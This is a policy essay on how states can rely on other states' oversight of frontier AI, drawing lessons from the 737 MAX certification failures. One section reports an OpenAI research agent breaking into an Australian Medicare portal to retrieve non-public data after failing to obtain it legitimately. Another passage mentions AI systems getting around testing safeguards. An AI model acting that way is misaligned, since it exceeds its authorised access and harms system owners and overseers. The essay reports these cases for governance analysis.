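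The panel criticized the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, though it did not object to delegation itself. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff and believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

Boeing had assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation of MCAS within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have moved the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and twice that in eight. The panel found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind this assumption, and it cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected a problem.

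A related assumption, that pilots would act immediately, did not allow for differences in training between countries. The United States required airline pilots to have 1,500 hours of experience, while some other countries let co-pilots start with a commercial licence. A regulator that accepted the American certificate therefore also accepted an assumption that might not fit its own pilots. The regulator could not easily have noticed this, because the final crew manual omitted the draft's description of MCAS. Even the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of what MCAS did.

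### Two crashes and the grounding

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing 189 people. FAA (2021) lists two faults in the plane's MCAS software among its safety issues: MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the airflow, and it could push the nose down again each time it reset.

On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but it let the aircraft keep flying. No other country grounded it either. In December, FAA staff estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, according to an analysis that a congressional committee released a year later.

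On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. The next day, China grounded its 96 MAX aircraft, about a quarter of all those delivered. Indonesia followed nine hours later. The FAA meanwhile issued a notice affirming that the MAX was airworthy. Australia, India, Singapore, EASA and others suspended flights on 12 March. The United States and Canada did so on 13 March, after more than 40 countries had acted.

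The countries that acted early had not discovered the flaw in MCAS. EASA cited similarities between the crashes, how unusual it was for a new aircraft to have two fatal accidents within six months, and its own lack of direct access to the investigation. Under Annex 13, which covers accident investigations, the state of design can take part in another state's inquiry but needs that state's consent to reveal what it learns. Other regulators are therefore "reliant on the State of Design to act in their interest", as the Joint Authorities Technical Review put it.

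The FAA wanted evidence linking the two crashes before it acted, a reasonable requirement for a technical agency. But it responded to the second crash more slowly than most other regulators, even though it had known more than they did about the first.

Small regulators could also refuse the aircraft. Fiji and Equatorial Guinea stopped flights a day before the FAA did. Kiribati, whose aviation oversight ICAO has never audited, followed on 14 March. They needed the legal power to stop flights and the will to use it, but not the ability to certify an airliner.

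### The review and the return to service

The FAA itself set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired the panel, and its other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. They spent two weeks reviewing certification documents at Boeing. Their recommendations included more experienced FAA engineers and earlier FAA involvement in new designs. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the findings a blow to the FAA's long-standing position as the leading aviation regulator.

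Several authorities then made their own decisions about when the aircraft could fly again.

| Authority | Stopped flights | Flights allowed or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |
| Brazil | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| China | 11 March 2019 | January 2023 |

Brazil followed the FAA within about a week. EASA ran its own flight tests and set some conditions of its own, such as explicitly allowing pilots to switch off a false stall warning and temporarily banning autopilot for certain high-precision landings. In January 2021 its director, Patrick Ky, said it would review American designs more independently in future. China's much longer delay is weaker evidence of a stricter technical review, because trade tensions with the United States may explain part of it.

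The FAA changed too. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 on 5 January 2024, the FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day.

### Why a second check can fail

EASA has more expertise than almost any other regulator, yet it had also approved the 737 MAX in 2017. A second check adds much only if it can catch what the first one missed. If the FAA misses one serious flaw in ten, and a second regulator independently misses half of all serious flaws, the chance that both miss the same flaw is:

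0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 1 in 20

But if the second regulator relies on the documents that reassured the first, the two will tend to miss the same flaws, and the chance that both miss a flaw could stay close to 1 in 10.

The United States had people who could understand MCAS, but the FAA had too few of them on the project and left too much of the judgement to the company. An audit of the whole American regulator might well have missed this. Trager and colleagues propose certifying jurisdictions for AI, and that approach has the same weakness, because a regulator that deserves its certificate can still make a serious mistake about one product.

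Even so, most countries would probably not be safer if they certified airliners themselves. The panel put the recent world average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and a country with only a handful of airworthiness engineers would be unlikely to improve on that alone. Such a country is better off relying on the FAA or EASA while keeping the power to refuse an aircraft.

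### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Frontier AI has no equivalent of Annex 8, so a government may learn about a foreign model's failure only when the developer decides to disclose it. This happened to Australia in 2026. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian institute, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

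Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
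| 15 September | The agency confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute had been told | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It found the breach while looking back through billions of agent runs, which may excuse some of the first 54 days, but it then waited another 29 days before sending an email. The message went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later.

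Services Australia could check its own server and confirmed the weakness within five days. It was much less able to check the agent, because OpenAI controlled the records of what its agent had done. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered to provide supporting evidence.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he considered its direct effects minor. His government now plans an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked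 where the government would find people able to do them.

ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the planned rules would cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. This would give Australia some leverage over OpenAI. But refusing OpenAI's products would not by itself have stopped the breach, because the agent was not a public product and reached the portal over the internet. By contrast, an airliner has to enter a country's airspace before it can crash there, and the country can close that airspace.

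### Britain and the cryptographic weaknesses

In December 2026, Britain learned about a danger through the American government. On 2 December, three US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA), one of the three, still urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

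Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said it had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office also agreed with the American assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic later said that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses and that the companies would not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

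Britain could judge the discovery because the centre is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that employs cryptographers. It is unclear from Whitehouse's public remarks whether the cryptographers reproduced the result or only examined the American evidence. A reviewer who sees only the first agency's evidence can repeat its mistakes, as EASA did with the FAA's. Britain still decided for itself how to respond, and kept its existing timetable, which requires the highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030.

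Most other governments received a public warning without the names of the algorithms. The case for secrecy is stronger here than in aviation, because a description of a cryptographic weakness could help attackers, while a full description of MCAS would mostly have helped pilots and regulators. Other governments can still take the main precaution, which is to adopt quantum-resistant encryption, because the standards for it are public. But they have to trust the United States and Britain about how urgent it is, and the two countries' assessments are not fully independent because they are close intelligence allies.

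### Which safeguards exist for frontier AI

A state can rely on another state's regulator more safely if the expert state discloses what it knows, a second state can check the findings, and the relying state can refuse the product. Each of these conditions is only partly met for frontier AI.

| Condition | Large airliners | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by the expert state | ICAO rules require it for information needed to keep an aircraft safe | No general duty; the United States briefs allies when it chooses |
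| A second state able to check | Several, including the EU, Canada, Brazil and China | Mainly Britain, if it has access to the models |
| A right to refuse the product | All states have it | Most states could ban a service, but few have specific powers over frontier models |

The American government scrutinises unreleased models. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites an Axios report that NSA oversight works like "a secret regulatory regime" and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Other countries cannot use the results of these reviews because they never see them. A foreign regulator can at least learn from a type certificate that a design has passed and which rules it met.

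European law partly fills the gap by requiring developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. That duty falls on companies, however, and a government outside the EU benefits only if the Commission passes the information on.

How well a body can check a model depends heavily on its access to that model. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own tests, so it is less likely to repeat a developer's mistakes than a body that only reviews documents. But developers give it access voluntarily, as the 17-day interruption in September 2026 showed. The European Commission has more secure access because it has the legal power to evaluate models, but it also needs enough specialists to use that power well. China has the expertise, but American developers are unlikely to give it their unreleased models.

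Governments can refuse an AI product without being able to test it. In 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about a month. A government also loses fairly little by refusing one company's model when rivals sell similar ones. Refusal is much less effective against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and it does not apply to an agent running inside a foreign company.

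States could improve disclosure without waiting for a new treaty. A government could make prompt incident reports a condition of selling AI services in its market, and require a developer to say which safety tests it ran itself and what it changed afterwards. The government should also give foreign developers and regulators an emergency contact, since OpenAI's warning took nine days to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute from a public inbox.

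## Who takes part in existing international AI bodies

In October 2023 the United Nations set up the AI Advisory Body, a temporary group of experts, to study how countries should govern AI together. Its final report a year later, *Governing AI for Humanity*, tallies countries' membership in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, and 118 belonged to none.

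The choice of initiatives explains part of this result. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, so only the G7 countries could have joined all seven. The experts also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which had nearly universal support. Even so, only 75 of the UN's 193 members had joined any of the seven.

Far fewer countries are now left out altogether. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue that every UN member can attend. In July 2026 China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to create an AI organisation. But the network that does the most technical work on testing still has only ten members. None of these four bodies can adopt binding safety standards.

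| Body | Members | Role | United States | China | What it offers states with little expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Nine countries and the European Union | Develops methods for testing advanced AI | Member | Not a member | Free guidance on how to test |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Assesses existing research on AI | Voted against appointing the experts | Voted in favour | A free annual assessment |
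| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | Discusses policy | Can attend, but objects to it | Can attend | A chance to speak and compare policies |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 38 founding members | Promotes cooperation and governance; not yet fully set up | Not a member | Founder and host | A promise of capacity-building |

### The evaluators' network

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and none are from Latin America. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven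 forward*. The AI Security Institute says the change refocuses the network on the science behind evaluation.

In 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, which is for independent evaluators. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British institute, outlines the guidance. Evaluators should first decide what they want to find out, then choose tests that suit it. They should record their settings so that others can compare results, and keep trying to draw out the model's best performance, since a weak attempt can make a capable model look harmless.

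The United States has had a large influence on this work. Its testing centre, CAISI, hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego. CAISI's parent agency, the standards agency NIST, reported that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of CAISI's own efforts and that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests (NIST 2026). The network's guidance also builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. This resembles dominating a committee by drafting its documents. The American draft may simply have been the best one, but countries outside the network had no seat from which to challenge it.

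Three members, including the institutes of Singapore and Canada, also published their own advice. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and settings around the model. Canada's argued that evaluators should be open about their methods but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model or cheat on a test.

The French institute's paper is the most useful of the three for a poor country because it covers what to do when time, computing power, access and expertise are short. It recommends that evaluators work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then start with a light test and go deeper if they see signs of a problem. This is sensible, but low-budget tests can understate a model's abilities, so a ministry could run the light test, find nothing and stop too early. Stating the test's limitations, as the paper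 advises, would help if the minister reads them.

### A joint test in ten languages

The network's members have also tested models together. Singapore's institute led one study of whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom also took part, and the United States was the only member that did not.

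The participants tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. An AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, and human annotators also reviewed responses. Singapore coordinated the work, and other participants contributed knowledge of the languages.

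The participants found that the safeguards varied in strength with the language and the type of harm. The AI judge's reliability also varied, so an evaluator who trusted it without human checks could get a wrong answer in some languages. The participants also concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to the local culture and that human annotators need clearer instructions.

The exercise is good evidence that states such as Kenya can contribute to testing, but weaker evidence that the network could jointly evaluate a frontier model before release. Anyone could download the two models, so no developer had to grant access, and the prompts did not measure dangerous abilities such as helping to design a biological weapon. Tests of such abilities need specialists who are harder to find, and governments are less willing to share the results.

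### The UN panel and the vote to appoint it

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025, but the United States requested a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026. The US representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

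The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing links to a state-owned bank. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The other 72 member states did not vote, so the 117 in favour make up about 61% of the UN's membership.

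The panel's 40 experts came from an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, no more than two can share a nationality. Americans and Chinese can therefore hold at most four seats together, although their countries build nearly all frontier AI. The rule prevents a few countries from dominating the panel as they do ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, where ten leading aviation states nominated nearly half of the members. It also limits how many people with first-hand experience training frontier AI can join, though the panel may consult outsiders informally.

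The panel assesses research that others have done. It must publish a report every year and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It doesn't set rules or recommend particular policies, and it covers only non-military AI. Its findings don't need UN approval, so diplomats cannot weaken a finding about a powerful country's companies, but no government has to accept the finding.

The UN's scientific panel on AI gives a small ministry a valuable free summary by leading experts at the same time as everyone else. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres is too optimistic in arguing that the panel will let every state engage "on an equal footing", whatever its technological capacity, because a state like Britain can also run its own tests. And since the panel relies on existing research, it could rarely tell the ministry whether a model released last week is dangerous.

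China wants the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain asked it to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements, which would help outsiders judge how much to trust its conclusions.

### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Companies, academics and civil society groups can take part alongside governments. The panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue. The next session is due in New York in 2027, although the advisory body had recommended two sessions a year.

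If each of the 193 governments spoke for five minutes at the two-day Dialogue, the speeches would take about 16 hours and leave almost no time for anything else. The Dialogue is therefore better suited to learning what other countries are doing than to working through a technical text.

The advisory body had also suggested that governments use such a forum to share serious AI incidents voluntarily, but governments can share only the incidents they know about. OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal 17 days before the Geneva session, but Australia could not have mentioned it there because OpenAI did not send its warning until September.

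The advisory body also proposed an "AI standards exchange", which would keep a register of definitions and existing standards, debate them and identify gaps. The experts had noticed that standards organisations use words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" without agreed definitions. A shared register would save a small regulator some work, but the regulator would still have to judge which standard is good enough.

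### China's new organisation

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

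Eight more countries signed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that will promote international cooperation and keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". That purpose is broad enough to include safety standards, but Chinese officials have so far emphasised practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (NPC Standing Committee, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). China was the first country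 to ratify it, and its foreign ministry was still talking about bringing the organisation into operation (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

The organisation includes many countries that the evaluators' network leaves out, but China, its founder and host, is the only member that builds frontier AI. If the organisation began writing safety standards, there would be no second frontier state to question a Chinese draft. Countries outside the evaluators' network have the same difficulty with American drafts, although that network at least includes Britain, whose institute can run serious tests of its own.

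Members of the Chinese-led organisation can still seek advice elsewhere. Kazakhstan, for instance, signed the Shanghai agreement in July and joined a mostly European appeal for control of frontier AI two months later.

### The September call

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared on 21 September. It mentions recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Its signatories made three requests:

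1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for qualified independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

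The second request directly addresses uneven expertise. Countries could share access to evaluation, so a government could get a trustworthy answer without first building its own testing institute. The text does not specify who would pay or how evaluators would get access to models that developers keep private. The third request is cautious, since governments can explore an institution for years without creating one.

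Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed. Eleven of the 20 countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed within days of his office learning about the Medicare breach.

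The United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea were not on the list, so only half of the evaluators' network signed. China, India and all Latin American governments were also absent. The list remained open to other leaders, but the original signatories are mostly countries that would use an international standards body, and few of them could supply it with frontier expertise.

Two days later, AI developers made similar requests at a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier AI and check whether others were keeping their commitments. Companies may have good reasons to want such standards,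 including having to meet one set of rules instead of many. But governments without their own evaluators would still have trouble telling whether a test proposed by a company was demanding or just one the company was used to.

### The Paris declaration

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. All except France had also signed the September call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists four civil society organisations and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

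The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including misuse for cyberattacks and loss of human control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, tools and results.

The repository could be the most useful part for a country with little expertise. An official could compare several evaluations of a model without asking the developer for each one. But evaluators would leave out findings that are too sensitive to make public safely, and those may be the ones a government most needs, such as how much a model helps someone trying to make a chemical weapon. Governments would still need a confidential way to share those findings.

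Another commitment is to comply strictly with safety standards that competent national authorities set or recognise, under their oversight. In the many countries without a frontier AI regulator, this commitment would have little effect unless the government could adopt another country's standards and rely on that country's checks.

The American and Chinese governments were absent from Paris. So were Google, Meta and every Chinese developer, although the declaration remained open for them to sign. Getting two leading American companies to sign was still an achievement, because companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. But a company's signature is less secure than a treaty obligation, and developers have already restricted a foreign institute's access to new models at their own government's request.

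### Training people to use AI or to check it

A country can ask for help in using AI, evaluating it or regulating it. Most of the offers so far concern use.

The UN's advisory body proposed a network of training and research centres that would give people access to expertise, computing power and data. It also argued that every country needs some ability to understand what AI can and cannot do, whether it buys, borrows or builds the technology, even if it doesn't need large numbers of computer scientists to build its own models. Reviewing a frontier developer's safety evidence would take more expertise than that.

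China's offers also seem to focus on using AI, with some training in policy. Its foreign ministry wants the new organisation to help countries share in AI's opportunities and gains. Fudan University in Shanghai has launched a programme for visiting scholars from the Global South, according to CGTN's *World AI Conference*. The university also hosts the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which opened in 2025 and covers subjects including capacity-building and ethical rules. Studying how countries govern AI could prepare a regulator well, but learning to test models also takes practice with them.

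Countries that already have some expertise can find help with evaluation more easily. In November 2026 Britain and Norway agreed to explore cooperation between the AI Security Institute and AI Norway, including exchanges on testing methods and on what advanced models can do. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no legal obligations and depends on available resources. Norway is rich enough to hire evaluators and send them to London. A poorer country can read the network's guidance and use Britain's free testing software, but it may have nobody to teach its staff how to use either.

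Training in regulation is the rarest of the three. UNESCO's method for assessing how ready a country is for AI can reveal gaps in that country's laws and institutions, and officials can compare policies at the Global Dialogue. Neither teaches an inspector to demand a document from a developer, recognise an incomplete answer and impose a penalty. ICAO's audits found that states have the most trouble with this last stage even in aviation, where training has existed for decades.

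The imbalance may partly reflect developing countries' different priorities. Danish (2026) sets out priorities for these countries in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, a paper for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank. He wants the UN panel to study access to frontier models, the financing of data centres, technology transfer and how countries could keep more of the value companies extract from their data. These concerns are mainly economic. A finance minister with a limited budget may reasonably prefer a project that improves crop yields to one that trains model evaluators.

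But Danish also wants money and training to help developing countries take part in AI negotiations, and he complains that there are too many overlapping forums. In July 2026 alone, the Global Dialogue met in Geneva, the evaluators' network met in Seoul and China held its signing ceremony in Shanghai, so a ministry with one AI specialist would have had to choose which to attend.

### Whether UN help makes countries more dependent

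Bradley McNeil, a doctoral student at McMaster University in Canada, argues in Tech Policy Press that the UN's approach reinforces the concentration of power it warns about. His main example is a proposed Global AI Fund, through which donors could help poorer countries get computing power, models and training. If the big technology companies supplied much of this help, the recipients would have more AI but would still depend on those companies. Building data centres at home might not end that dependence, because a local firm could use Nvidia chips, rent cloud services from Amazon or Microsoft and run OpenAI's models.

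McNeil also thinks the UN panel has misidentified the problem as countries' exclusion from the AI economy. He argues that none of its recommendations would shift control over chips, data or models, though he concedes that the UN has no power to impose such a shift.

The advisory body's report, published two years before McNeil's article, comes closest to a reply. The experts noted that none of the 100 largest computing clusters able to train big AI models was in a developing country. (They cannot have counted China as a developing country, since it has many of the largest clusters.) They considered it unrealistic to promise poorer countries computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to obtain, and aimed instead to "put a floor under the AI divide", partly through shared resources such as open models.

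This is a fair answer for a government that would otherwise get nothing. Refusing a free model would not give it control over a chip factory, and developing countries are asking for access. At the Security Council, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also called for open-source tools to spread capabilities and control more widely. His company hosts open models and would benefit from this, but his argument could still be right.

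McNeil's criticism is stronger when applied to regulators. Suppose a developer trains a ministry's staff, gives them free access to its model and teaches them its testing method. The staff may learn a lot, but they will also learn to look for the problems the developer already knows about. The ministry may also hesitate to penalise a company whose help it could lose. The same risks arise if the help comes from a Chinese company or a Chinese-led organisation. A fund could reduce these risks by giving the ministry money to hire its own evaluators and choose its own suppliers.
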